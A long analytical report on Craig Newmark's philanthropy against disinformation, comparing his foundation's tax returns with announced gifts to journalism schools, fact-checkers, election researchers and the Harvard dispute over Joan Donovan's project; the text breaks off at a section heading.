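# Craig Newmark Philanthropies' Grants Against Disinformation and AI-Generated Misinformation

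## How Newmark gives and what the public records show

Craig Newmark is an American entrepreneur who started Craigslist, a classified advertising website, in San Francisco in 1995. He worked in its customer service for about twenty years, and the company made him rich. Since 2016 he has given money away under the name Craig Newmark Philanthropies. The name covers a private foundation, which files its taxes as the Craig Newmark Foundation, and other, less transparent channels. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation and one of his grantees, lists his causes as trustworthy journalism and the information ecosystem, voter protection, women in technology, and veterans and military families. Cybersecurity later became prominent too. Work against false information has no separate budget and falls under several of these causes.

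In December 2016, a month after the US presidential election, the foundation gave $1 million to the Poynter Institute, a journalism training centre in Florida. Inside Philanthropy quotes Newmark as wanting to "stand against deceptive and fake news". Two months later, in an interview for Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2017), he spoke of a "national, possible global crisis" and said he had committed $6 million as a start. His conviction dates from around 1970, when a high-school history teacher in New Jersey taught him why democracies need a free press. He still sums up the lesson for interviewers as "a trustworthy press is the immune system of democracy".

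He also had a personal reason. He told Nieman Lab that around 2010 a rich man paid for a fake-news campaign against him. He could not answer it without compromising law-enforcement operations, so he spent years following the money. The experience left him preferring to promote trustworthy journalism rather than fight fake news directly. This makes his grants against disinformation harder to count, because he saw a gift to a journalism school as a defence against disinformation in itself.

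Some people suspect that Newmark funds journalism out of guilt. In 2018, David Streitfeld of The New York Times cited researchers' estimate that Craigslist had cost US newspapers $5 billion over seven years. An interviewer asked Newmark about this in 2019, in Quartz's *The endgame of Craigslist founder's $85 million in donations to journalism*. He replied that newspapers' circulation revenue had been falling since television news arrived in the 1950s, but acknowledged that Craigslist probably "had an effect".

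Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is any false or misleading content, whether spread deliberately or by mistake. Funders also use the broader term "information integrity" for work meant to keep public information accurate and trustworthy. That term covers a journalism school as well as a team that traces a foreign propaganda campaign, though only the team works on disinformation in the strict sense.

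### How a grant is made

Craig Newmark Philanthropies has no employees and contracts out its accounting, legal and communications work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Craigslist Founder Signs Giving Pledge and Narrows Focus* (2026). The Craig Newmark Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2020, its annual tax return, lists two officers: Newmark, who was unpaid, and a chief financial officer, who worked thirty hours a week for $110,000 a year. Two public relations firms received a total of $152,203 that year.

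Newmark told Quartz that most grants begin when someone approaches him, sometimes formally and sometimes in a chat at a conference. If he likes what he hears, he may invite a proposal. He then considers how it fits with existing efforts and whether the applicant is willing to work with other news organisations, and he may ask people in the news business what they think. His grants are unrestricted by default, so recipients may spend the money on any part of their work. After that, "my job is to get out of their way", he told Inside Philanthropy's *Catching Up With Craig*.

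For grants to news organisations, Newmark takes his rules from the American Press Institute, a nonprofit that has published principles for funders of nonprofit media. Inside Philanthropy's *Craig Newmark Philanthropies* notes that his website links to them. He has summarised them as "be hands off and be transparent" and, in the earlier Nieman Lab interview, as being transparent and doing no harm, though he added that he was oversimplifying. Such rules are meant to keep donors from steering coverage and to let readers know who is paying.

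Newmark is hands-off with his grantees, but he still has wishes for their work. He told Nieman Lab that he did not want to "hassle" Poynter about its gift, but added that he hoped it would expand its fact-checking network and help newsrooms fight trolls and harassment. More recently, he has worked through grantees to spread his own campaign, which urges people to pause for nine seconds before clicking on a suspicious link. The campaign concerns cybersecurity rather than journalism, and nothing about it suggests that he has interfered with a newsroom.

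Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, defended the approach to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, saying that people closer to the work often know better than the donor how to spend the money. But a donor who attaches few conditions and employs nobody to check on results will leave little record of what the grants did. Newmark admitted to the Chronicle that he "used to wing it", and he has since moved journalism down his list of priorities.

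### What the tax returns show

Every private foundation in the United States must file a Form 990-PF each year, and the IRS's *Form 990-PF* (2023) is marked "Open to Public Inspection" on its first page. The foundation must report its assets, its officers' pay, and each grant it paid, with the recipient's name and address, the purpose and the amount. It must also calculate the minimum it is legally required to pay out, roughly 5% of its assets. Newmark's foundation pays far more than the minimum. Its *Form 990-PF* for 2021 lists $31.4 million in grants against a minimum of $9.7 million, and its *Form 990-PF* for 2022 shows grants of nearly five times the minimum.

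The 2023 figures come from Granted AI and the 2024 figures from Grantable's *Craig Newmark Foundation*, two grant databases that extract data from tax returns. A third database, Intellispect, lists a total of $109,271,782 for 2016 to 2021. Subtracting the amounts in the 2020 and 2021 returns leaves about $54.4 million for 2016 to 2019.

| Year | Grants paid, all causes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | about $54.4 million | Subtraction from Intellispect's total |
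| 2020 | $23,490,000 | Craig Newmark Foundation return |
| 2021 | $31,369,000 | Craig Newmark Foundation return |
| 2022 | $41,599,500 | Craig Newmark Foundation return |
| 2023 | $43.3 million | Granted AI |
| 2024 | $12.6 million | Grantable |

A rough check supports the first row. A foundation that pays out more than the minimum may carry the surplus forward for five years, so the 2020 return still lists surpluses of $1.1 million for 2016, $5.9 million for 2017, $28.3 million for 2018 and $4.5 million for 2019. These total $39.8 million, so the foundation distributed at least that much over the four years. The remaining $14.6 million is plausible for four years of minimum payouts by a foundation that held $172 million at the end of 2019. The surpluses also show that 2018 was by far the biggest of those years for payouts.

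The database figures are less reliable than the returns. Granted AI lists $83.2 million for 2022, exactly twice the amount on the foundation's own return, so it evidently counted that year's list twice. Its 2023 figure agrees with Grantable's. Grantable's figures for 2024 are inconsistent. The same page reports $12.6 million in grants, $15.9 million in qualifying distributions (the payments that count towards the legal minimum) and $43.6 million in total giving. The $12.6 million figure matches Grantable's list of seven grants but is provisional.

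A bigger limitation, which applies to every year, is that the foundation lists the purpose of each grant only as "general purpose", whether the money went to a food bank or to an organisation that tracks propaganda. A grant with this label can still be for a particular project. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that in December 2023 Newmark gave $250,000 to TechSoup, a charity that helps other charities with technology, for its Digital Resilience Program. Granted AI's list for 2023 shows the same sum to TechSoup as "general purpose". The label therefore can't be used to identify grants for specific projects, and there is no official total for work against disinformation, so any quoted total comes from sorting the recipients by hand.

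InfluenceWatch's *Craig Newmark Foundation*, a hostile profile, describes the foundation as a backer of left-of-center journalism that seeks to suppress right-of-center narratives. Some recipients on the grant lists fit the first half of that description, such as the Progressive Change Institute, which received $50,000 in 2020. But the Bob Woodruff Foundation, a veterans' charity, received $4.6 million that same year, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, received $250,000 in 2022. The lists contain only names and amounts, so they can't settle the claim about suppression.

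### Sorting one year by hand

The 2021 return shows how much depends on the sorting. Four of its 39 grants look like the obvious candidates:

- $5,000,000 to Harvard, for research on disinformation
- $500,000 to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal group that works on voting rights
- $500,000 to Advance Democracy, a nonprofit in McLean, Virginia
- $250,000 to Disinformation Index Inc, which rates news sites for the risk that they carry disinformation

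Together they come to $6.25 million, or about 20% of the year's grants. Adding the $3 million that went to the Aspen Institute, a Washington policy organisation, brings the total to $9.25 million, or about 29%.

Both percentages rest on assumptions that the return cannot confirm. It doesn't link the Advance Democracy grant to a project, and without that grant the lower figure falls to 18%. Aspen is a more serious problem because its grants are so large. It received $3 million in 2020, $3 million in 2021, $4.25 million in 2022 and, by Granted AI's figures, $5 million in 2023, about 11% of everything the foundation paid in those four years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes Aspen Digital, the institute's technology and media programme, as one of Newmark's cybersecurity partners. If the 2021 money went to cybersecurity, it belongs in a different category. Until someone documents how the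 Advance Democracy grant and Aspen's 2021 grant were used, it is safer to leave both unclassified.

The total is much larger if information integrity is taken in its broadest sense. The 2021 list also includes $2.5 million each for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, as well as $1 million for the journalism school that bears Newmark's name. With those and a handful of smaller grants to press groups and the writers' organisation PEN America, the total passes $16 million, just over half of that year's giving. Newmark's own theory of the immune system would favour this broader count, though it is hard to call it a count of work against disinformation.

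Even a paid grant may not be final. The foundation's 2022 list includes an unexplained entry of minus $209,000 for Harvard, presumably a refund or a correction.

### Money that leaves the public record

The returns have never covered all of Newmark's giving. Fortune (2023) reported that he donated $81 million in 2022 through the foundation and a separate Craig Newmark Philanthropic Fund. The foundation's return accounts for $41.6 million of that. Up to $39 million does not appear on the foundation's grant list, though some of it may be pledges he had not yet paid.

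The gap has probably widened since then. On its 2020 and 2021 returns, the foundation answered "No" when asked whether it had paid money into a donor-advised fund under its own influence. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account at a sponsoring organisation, which makes grants on the donor's recommendation and does not have to disclose publicly which donor recommended which grant. According to Grantable, $10 million of the $12.6 million that the foundation paid in 2024 went to such a fund at Fidelity. That year's list names only six other recipients, the largest being Blue Star Families, a charity for military families, with $1.3 million. The foundation's return would not show whether Newmark recommended any grants to disinformation researchers from the Fidelity account.

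The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that, as of 2023, the foundation held $154 million and Newmark had moved the rest of his Craigslist stake, valued at $392 million, into a 501(c)(4) organisation whose declared aims largely overlap with the foundation's. These "social welfare" organisations, as US tax law calls them, may lobby and take some part in politics. They do not file a Form 990-PF and are exempt from the 5% payout rule for private foundations. They do file their own return, so grants from this money need not be secret, but the Chronicle did not name the organisation, and a reader who checks only the foundation will miss those grants.

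Regranting hides the final recipients of some of Newmark's money. The Bob Woodruff Foundation passed $4.5 million of it to 34 charities in 2024, but Craig Newmark Philanthropies' own lists show only the Bob Woodruff Foundation.

### The competing totals

Because the returns give so little information about purpose, people tend to quote round numbers, which disagree. Craig Newmark Philanthropies' web page *Promoting the Truth* lists more than $50 million in past gifts to independent newsrooms, journalism schools and "nonpartisan truth-tellers". Streitfeld had already reported $50 million in media gifts over a single year in October 2018. In 2019, Quartz reported more than $85 million since 2017 for restoring trust in journalism. That same year, the Benton Institute's *Craigslist's nerdy founder wants to change the world* quoted Newmark himself as giving a figure of over $90 million, but for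 journalism, cybersecurity and countering "information warfare" combined. By January 2026, the reported figure for journalism had grown to nearly $200 million, including gifts to startups, investigative outlets, local news and the journalism school, according to Briefly's *Craig Newmark explains why he's pulling back on funding journalism*.

None of these figures is a total for work against disinformation, and the larger ones cannot consist only of money the foundation had paid. By the end of 2019 it had paid out about $54 million for all causes, including veterans, so the $85 million must include pledges, money from other channels, or both. Counting pledges raises a total before the money is paid. For example, the Chronicle of Philanthropy dates a $20 million gift to The Markup to 2018, but the foundation was still paying The Markup $2.5 million a year in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The $200 million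 figure has the same problem on a larger scale, since the foundation's grants to all causes from 2016 to 2024 total about $207 million, including $10 million that went into the Fidelity fund.

Newmark told the Chronicle that he has already written cheques for roughly $450 million across all causes. A press notice from Craig Newmark Philanthropies puts the total at more than $500 million, including gifts to pigeon rescue. The foundation's grant totals through 2024 come to $207 million, less than half of either figure. Gifts made before 2016 and after 2024 explain part of the gap.

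## Grants to fact-checkers, journalism schools and trust-in-news projects

Newmark's journalism grants are based on the expectation that reporters who verify claims properly will repeat fewer falsehoods. Readers who can tell which outlets do this should trust them more, and false stories should then reach fewer people. He told Poynter (2018) that he wanted a multiplier effect from funding people with solid track records. He hoped journalists would reach a tipping point where they "get tired of the misinformation and fight back".

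Fact-checking is weakest at its last step, reaching readers. People who believe a rumour may never see the article that corrects it, and an article that repeats a rumour to deny it may spread it to new readers. Newmark gave the American Press Institute $200,000 to work on problems like these. Craig Newmark Philanthropies says the ideas the institute would look into include "strategic silence", in which a newsroom declines to cover a falsehood at all, and the "truth sandwich", in which a reporter puts the facts before and after the false claim.

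### Ethics centres and journalism schools

Newmark's two large gifts to Poynter were for journalism ethics rather than fact-checking, though Poynter houses several fact-checking programs. PolitiFact rates politicians' statements, the International Fact-Checking Network connects fact-checkers around the world, and MediaWise teaches the public to check what they see online.

The first grant was a $1 million gift to Poynter in December 2016, which established an ethics chair. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, shows that the foundation paid Poynter $500,000 in 2016. Craig Newmark Philanthropies later dated the whole gift to 2017, so the foundation probably paid the other half that year.

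In February 2019, Craig Newmark Philanthropies announced another $5 million for a Center for Ethics and Leadership at Poynter, led by Kelly McBride, who also took the ethics chair. The centre would run fellowships for working journalists, publish yearly research on trust and ethics, and advise companies that wanted to be more trusted. Newmark was then on the Poynter Foundation's board. The announcement mentions PolitiFact, the fact-checking network and MediaWise only as other parts of Poynter. In 2017, Newmark had hoped that his money would help the network grow. A gift for ethics may have freed up other funds for it, but neither gift counts as a grant for fact-checking.

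The same announcement included $10 million for Columbia Journalism School, to endow a professorship and a centre for journalism ethics and security. The school planned to strengthen its compulsory ethics classes and teach more about image manipulation, algorithmic bias and the protection of sources.

These two gifts totaled $15 million, more than the $12 million that the foundation paid to all its grantees in 2019. Siviq's copy of that year's return lists $2.75 million for Columbia and nothing for Poynter. Poynter does not appear on the lists for 2020, 2021 or 2022 either, so if Newmark paid the $5 million in full, he did it in another year or through another channel. The 2016 and 2019 returns give purposes more specific than "general purpose", but these mostly describe the recipient, such as "to promote learning" for Columbia.

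Newmark's biggest gift to a school was the $20 million he gave the City University of New York (CUNY) graduate journalism school in 2018. The school took his name that summer. In a statement quoted in The Forward's *Craigslist Founder*, he said that trustworthy news was under attack and "somebody has to stand up." *A Tech Billionaire Takes on... Tech* (2018) reports that the money was for an endowment and the school's News Integrity Initiative. In 2024 he gave another $10 million to start a fundraising campaign meant to make the school free for all its students.

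The News Integrity Initiative addressed false information more directly than the school's ordinary teaching did, but its work was broad. The Ford Foundation's *Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism CUNY Foundation* records $1 million in August 2018 for building trust between newsrooms and communities, mainly by convening people and making smaller grants. In September 2019 the Ford Foundation approved another $250,000 to build a coalition against misinformation and disinformation, with a focus on vulnerable communities. That grant ended in February 2021. Newmark's $20 million gift covered both the endowment and the initiative, so it can't be counted as money against disinformation, even if one accepts his theory about the press.

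### Verification, labels and volunteer editors

Nine organisations brought together by Google News Lab founded First Draft in 2015. It taught journalists how to use eyewitness photos and videos and how to spot fakes. In its best-known project, CrossCheck, newsrooms covering the 2017 elections in France, Britain and Germany checked each other's work and debunked false stories. First Draft joined Harvard's Shorenstein Center in October 2017 and left in early 2019.

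Newmark was one of several philanthropic backers of First Draft. The Craig Newmark Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2020 lists $200,000 for it, and the foundation's lists for 2019, 2021 and 2022 include no other grants to it. Any earlier support must have come before 2019 or from outside the foundation. First Draft closed in June 2022, and its work moved to the Information Futures Lab at Brown University's School of Public Health. The Internet Archive keeps a copy of First Draft's website, so the guides and training materials are still available.

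The Trust Project tries to help readers rather than reporters. It asks news sites to publish standard disclosures, which it calls Trust Indicators, such as who wrote a story, who funds the outlet, and whether a piece is news or opinion. Platforms can also use this information to decide what to show people. When the project became an independent nonprofit, Craig Newmark Philanthropies announced a combined $2.25 million in gifts from Newmark, Facebook and the Democracy Fund, a US foundation. The only clear figure for Newmark's own giving is the $500,000 his foundation paid the project in 2022.

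Disclosures help only the readers who look at them, and people who already distrust the mainstream press have little reason to look. A label shows that an outlet follows certain procedures, which is some evidence that a story is accurate but doesn't guarantee it.

The most recent grant in this group supports Wikipedia. On 25 November 2026, Wikimedia NYC's *Craig Newmark Philanthropies renews support for Wikicurious* announced new money for a programme that teaches beginners to edit the encyclopedia. It gave no amount. The grant pays for:

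- a year-long fellowship for organisers from different regions of the United States
- tools that help newcomers get advice from experienced editors on Wikipedia's talk pages
- a liaison who helps people request corrections to articles, including biographies of themselves

Since 2024, Wikicurious has trained more than 800 new editors at over 20 free events in six states and Puerto Rico. The articles that participants worked on have received nearly two million views. Both figures measure outputs, and the second is generous because it counts every view of an article, however small the participant's edit. The announcement does not include the number of trainees still editing months later, which would better indicate whether the training worked.

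The table compares Newmark's announcements with the foundation's grant lists for 2016 and 2019 to 2022. It also includes The Markup and THE CITY, two newsrooms discussed below.

| Recipient | Announced | On those lists | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poynter | $1 million, then $5 million | $500,000 | Created an ethics chair, then an ethics centre |
| Columbia Journalism School | $10 million | $3.1 million to the university, purpose of $325,000 unclear | Planned an ethics and security centre |
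| CUNY journalism school | $20 million, then $10 million | $1 million | Took Newmark's name; aims to become free |
| First Draft | – | $200,000 | Closed in June 2022 |
| Trust Project | Share of a joint $2.25 million | $500,000 | Became an independent nonprofit |
| Wikicurious | No amount given | Began in 2024 | Renewed in November 2026 |
| The Markup | $20 million | $7.5 million | CalMatters acquired it in 2024 |
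| THE CITY | Millions | None | Newmark cut support to $10,000 in 2023 |

The gaps do not mean that Newmark broke his promises, because he also gives through other channels and may have paid some of the money in 2017, 2018 or after 2022. But the foundation could not have paid both of the $20 million gifts of 2018 in full that year, because its grants to all causes came to about $32 million.

### Evidence on fact-checking and media literacy

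MediaWise has better evidence behind it than most of these programmes, but Newmark was not its main backer. Google's charitable arm paid for its launch in 2018, and Facebook supported its course for older adults. Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock tested that course in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (2022). Accuracy at telling true news from false rose from 64% to 85% among the 143 people who took the course, and from 55% to 57% in a comparison group of 238. The gain is large, but the two groups already differed before the course began, so it is unclear how much of it would carry over to people with less interest in the subject.

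Fact-checks also change beliefs when people read them. For *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading one reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. This supports the first part of Newmark's theory but provides little evidence about the last part, because the experimenters showed people the fact-checks, which nobody does in ordinary life.

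A third approach, called prebunking, warns people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 participants across five experiments in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). Warnings in text or video could still work after a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade faster. Refreshing people's memory of the lesson helped its effects last. If so, a one-off training session is unlikely to have a lasting effect unless somebody pays for a follow-up.

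None of these studies measured the effect of a Newmark grant. They suggest that the methods can work on people who receive them for at least a few weeks, so it matters how many people a programme reaches and how often. An ethics centre or a journalism school is even harder to evaluate, because it would affect readers only through its students, their employers and what those employers publish, and no experiment of this kind could isolate that effect.

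### Newmark's own verdict

Newmark judges his journalism grants fairly harshly. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026 that many of his efforts had worked less well than he wanted, and journalism became a secondary cause for him after some of the grants disappointed. In a Nieman Lab interview that month, which Briefly summarises, he admitted that he had not understood how much audience development and marketing mattered in journalism. Reaching an audience is again the weak point in his theory, and he had some warning of it, since years earlier his website had promoted TruthBuzz, a contest for ways to get verified facts to the widest possible audience.

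The Chronicle's main example is The Markup. Detrick (2018) reported in *Craig Newmark Is Funding a Major New Media Venture* that its founders were Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, formerly of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and Sue Gardner, formerly of the Wikimedia Foundation. Newmark's $20 million gift paid for the launch. In 2019, before The Markup had published anything, it dismissed Angwin as editor, and Nieman Lab reported that most of the editorial staff had resigned. Angwin later returned as part of a new leadership team. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics, acquired The Markup in 2024.

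The Markup was not obviously a failure. It did launch, and in 2022 its reporters showed that hospital websites were sending patients' information to Facebook. An acquisition by another nonprofit can also keep a newsroom's work going. But The Markup did not become a lasting independent institution, and it is reasonable to expect one from $20 million. It is a weaker test of Newmark's theory about disinformation, because its subject was the conduct of technology companies, and false stories were at most a part of that.

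Newmark's change of priorities hurt newsrooms that relied on him. THE CITY, a nonprofit that covers New York, listed him among donors of $2 million to $4 million. In September 2023, Semafor reported that he had cut his support that year to $10,000. THE CITY's funding had fallen by at least $1.5 million even though its audience had grown by 33%, according to Nieman Lab (2023). Its contributions in 2021 were just over $7.5 million. It avoided layoffs by cutting working hours by 20%, and a state programme made up part of the lost wages. The resulting pay cut was 15%, according to West Side Spirit's *Craigslist Founder Pledges $100M to Vets’ Causes* (2023).

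Newmark was not the only cause. The Ford Foundation did not renew its grant, which it described as one-time pandemic support, and Semafor reported that THE CITY had overestimated its budget and hired people it could not afford. Still, when a donor gives a local newsroom millions and then almost nothing, small donations are unlikely to fill the gap quickly. THE CITY's executive director appealed to readers for money that December, halfway through a year-end campaign that had raised less than half its target.

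Newmark told West Side Spirit that he had not abandoned journalism but had built a network and was handing the work to others. He named Joel Simon, who runs a programme at the CUNY school to protect journalists from harassment. In the January 2026 interview with Nieman Lab, quoted by the blog Superpunch, Newmark said he had only recently understood the dangers effective journalists face and was still putting some money into keeping them safe.

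Newmark's defenders see his admission of mistakes as a strength. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that humility is "a really effective attribute" in a donor. That is fair, but Newmark has described his mistakes only in broad terms. Other funders would learn more if he said which grants failed and how he could tell.

Bella DeVaan, who co-wrote a report critical of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by the very rich to give away at least half their wealth, praised the gifts to CUNY, a public university. She thinks too many donors support rich universities that mainly serve students from wealthy families. Her argument is a good one for the CUNY gifts, but it applies less well to Newmark's giving as a whole, which also included the $10 million for Columbia and $5 million for Harvard. Newmark now seems to agree with her, as he told the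 Chronicle that he sees more effective work coming from the grassroots than from "prestigious" news organisations.

In a January 2026 post about his successes, Newmark named Wikipedia, the CUNY school and The Forward, a Jewish news organisation in New York, but did not include a fact-checking organisation among his examples.

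## Grants to disinformation researchers and election-protection groups

Besides checking whether a claim is true, disinformation researchers study where it started, who spread it and whether those people were working together. Newmark gave large sums to this research from 2019 onwards. In 2021 he told Inside Philanthropy that he was looking for people who could work out where disinformation comes from and "how to counter and disrupt it". He also funded voting-rights groups, whose concern is more immediate because a voter who believes a false election date may miss the chance to vote.

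### How researchers track a false claim about voting

The best-known example is the Election Integrity Partnership, set up in the summer of 2020 by the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Graphika, a company that maps social networks. Newmark funded both university centres, and Inside Philanthropy reported that he supported the partnership itself.

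The partnership treated each case as a "ticket", much as an IT help desk does:

1. An analyst, an election official or an outside group noticed a suspicious claim and opened a ticket.
2. Analysts checked that it concerned voting or the result. Ordinary falsehoods about candidates were out of scope. They saved copies of the posts and looked for reliable information that confirmed or contradicted them.
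3. They traced the claim across platforms to find the early posts and the accounts that gave it a large audience.
4. A manager decided whether to publish the findings, alert election officials, report the posts to a platform or just keep watching.

The platform then decided what to do under its own rules.

One of the biggest cases came from Maricopa County, Arizona, where voters complained that poll workers had given them Sharpie pens whose ink soaked through the ballot. A widely shared video turned the complaint into a claim that officials were spoiling votes for Donald Trump. The county replied that its machines could read the ink, and that the printed columns on the two sides of the ballot were offset so a stain could not count as a vote.

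The partnership handled 639 tickets, according to its report *The Long Fuse* (2021), and 72% of them involved attempts to cast doubt on the election's legitimacy. Platforms labelled 21% of the web addresses the partnership reported to them, removed 13% and put 1% behind a warning. They did nothing about the other 65%.

The research was accurate on the biggest stories. Courts rejected the main fraud claims, and a hand count in Georgia confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. Some tickets may still have been wrong, because analysts had to judge many posts within hours.

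The partnership's influence on platforms is harder to establish. The platforms acted on 35% of what it reported, but they had their own monitoring teams and might have found many of the same posts anyway. Nobody held back a random sample of reports to see what the platforms would have done without them.

The partnership did not measure any effect on voters. The most relevant evidence comes from another group that Newmark funded, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, CSMaP's Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers to Twitter feeds from the 2016 election. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian influence accounts, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The result covers one campaign on one platform, and false claims from a sitting president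 may well matter more. Still, it is a reason not to assume that exposing a disinformation campaign protects many votes.

### Who received the money

The table sets the reported gifts beside the foundation's grant lists for 2020 to 2022.

| Recipient | Reported gift | On the foundation's lists | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Internet Observatory | $5 million | None | Staff and teaching |
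| Center for an Informed Public | $1 million | $100,000 to the university's foundation (2020) | Rapid research on election falsehoods |
| Harvard's Shorenstein Center | $1 million, then $5 million | $5 million (2021), minus $209,000 (2022) | Research on media manipulation |
| CSMaP | $929,000, $400,000 and a third gift | $100,000 (2021) and $400,000 (2022) to the university, purpose unclear | Research on social media and politics |
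| Lawyers' Committee | $500,000 | $500,000 (2021) | Countering election falsehoods aimed at communities of colour |
| Brennan Center | – | $1 million (2022) | Not stated |
| Atlantic Council | – | $250,000 (2020), $641,000 (2022) | Not stated |
| German Marshall Fund | – | $350,000 (2020) | Not stated |
| Disinformation Index Inc | – | $250,000 (2021) | Not stated |

Craig Newmark Philanthropies' *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (2019) announced the Stanford gift on 25 July 2019, and Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute published an announcement under the same title. The money would help recruit nearly a dozen people to work under Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer. They planned to offer a computer science course on how people abuse internet services and to advise Congress and technology companies on protecting the 2020 election.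 Stanford is missing from the foundation's lists for the next three years, so any payments in those years came from another account.

The Washington figures differ but are probably consistent. *Disinformation Poses a Serious Threat to Democracy*, an Inside Philanthropy article from June 2024, puts Newmark's support for the centre's rapid-response research at $1 million. The Craig Newmark Foundation paid the university's foundation $100,000 in 2020 and nothing in the next two years. But the Craig Newmark Foundation's tax return covers only $23.5 million of the $100 million in grants that Inside Philanthropy reported for Newmark in 2020. Most or all of the $1 million most likely came through his separate Philanthropic Fund. The $100,000 may be part of the $1 million or a separate gift.

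In *Launching multilingual research project studying election disinformation* (2021), New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics thanks Newmark for $929,000 that helped it launch in 2019 and $400,000 for graduate research in 2020. The foundation's 2020 list, however, has no grant to the university. Newmark also donated an unstated amount in 2021 to carry the multilingual project through the 2022 midterm elections.

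Among the election-protection groups, only the Lawyers' Committee has both a matching payment and a reported purpose related to false information. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, works on voting rights, redistricting and mass incarceration, and Inside Philanthropy reported that Newmark was interested in all three, so its $1 million is better classed as general support for democracy. The Atlantic Council and the German Marshall Fund both employ people who track foreign influence campaigns, but they are broad foreign-policy organisations and the foundation did not say which programmes it was funding.

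Newmark made other election grants that do not appear on those lists. Inside Philanthropy reported grants of $5 million in late 2019 to the Leadership Conference Education Fund, for voting rights and the 2020 census, and $1 million in 2020 to Electionland, a ProPublica project that reported on voting problems. Newmark later gave $100,000 to the California Voter Foundation for a network whose work includes curbing election falsehoods.

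### The Harvard dispute

Joan Donovan, a sociologist who studies media manipulation, joined Harvard in December 2018 to run the Technology and Social Change project at the Kennedy School of Government's Shorenstein Center. Her team published case studies of manipulation campaigns and trained journalists to recognise them. Newmark had given the project $1 million by February 2021. The Shorenstein Center later announced his $5 million gift for new researchers, fellows and initiatives. Some of the money also helped launch a separate project on internet governance.

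Harvard closed the project in August 2023. That December, Donovan accused the university of shutting it down to protect its relations with donors linked to Meta, Facebook's parent company. Her lawyers set out the case in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023). She did not accuse Newmark, one of the donors from whom she had raised money, of any pressure.

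By her account, the trouble began in October 2021. She had obtained the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked, and was planning a public archive. On 29 October she described their importance to a meeting of the Kennedy School's donors and advisers. Elliot Schrage, formerly Facebook's head of communications, objected angrily. Ten days later the dean, Douglas Elmendorf, emailed her questions about her methods that she thought echoed Facebook's talking points. In December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the foundation of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, pledged $500 million to Harvard for an institute on artificial and natural intelligence.

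Donovan says that Elmendorf told her on 24 August 2022 that he was winding the project down. She could not raise money, start new projects or hire anyone except to replace people who left. Four days earlier, he had attended the wedding of Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, whom he had advised when she was an undergraduate. Donovan also says he told her that he could have ignored a smaller team.

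Harvard denied all of this. According to Bajak's *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook* (2023), the Kennedy School said that its research projects must have a faculty leader and that Donovan was a staff member. The school said it had looked for a professor to take over, found none, and given the project more than a year to finish. It denied firing her and said most of her team had stayed in research roles. It also pointed out that none of the Zuckerberg money had gone to the Kennedy School. Harvard said it had offered her an adjunct post, which she declined, according to CJR's *Joan Donovan speaks out about Meta and her ouster from Harvard* (2023). The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement in her departure.

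Donovan's evidence is circumstantial. The timing and the friendships fit her account, but the disclosure contains no message in which anyone at Meta asks Harvard to close the project. Harvard's handling of the archive also counts against the broader charge. Harvard opened it to the public in October 2023, and Bajak reported that the Kennedy School team had made only about 160 of the more than 800 redactions Meta requested.

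Harvard's explanation also has gaps. Donovan had directed the project for more than three years, with a Harvard professor, Latanya Sweeney, as co-principal investigator. Donovan says that deans could waive the faculty rule and that she knew of no search for a new leader. The rule does not fully explain why the school began to enforce it in 2022 after tolerating a breach for so long. But a university can end a staff-led project for many reasons, including an internal quarrel, and the disclosure records much friction between Donovan and her centre's leaders.

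Donovan also alleged in her complaint that Harvard had kept all of the $12 million she had raised, according to GBH's *Harvard whistleblower Joan Donovan files complaint against her former employer* (2023). She asked federal officials to look into whether Harvard had misled donors and misappropriated their gifts, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported. The US Department of Education would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, while the Massachusetts attorney general's office said it was reviewing the complaint, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder*.

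The disclosure conceals the donors' names. "Donor E" gave $5 million for the project, and about $3.1 million of it remained when Elmendorf allegedly refused to consider giving it back. Donor E may be Newmark, whose gift matches in size and purpose, but the disclosure also mentions another $5 million donor. Donor E's agreement left research decisions to the school and let the dean redirect the money after consulting the donor. "Donor A" had attached more conditions to its $830,000, and could stop paying if Donovan left and Harvard failed to find a replacement Donor A accepted. When a donor sets few conditions, the institution may keep the money after the person the donor wanted to back leaves.

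No evidence connects the unexplained entry of minus $209,000 for Harvard in 2022 to Donovan's project.

### The charge of political bias

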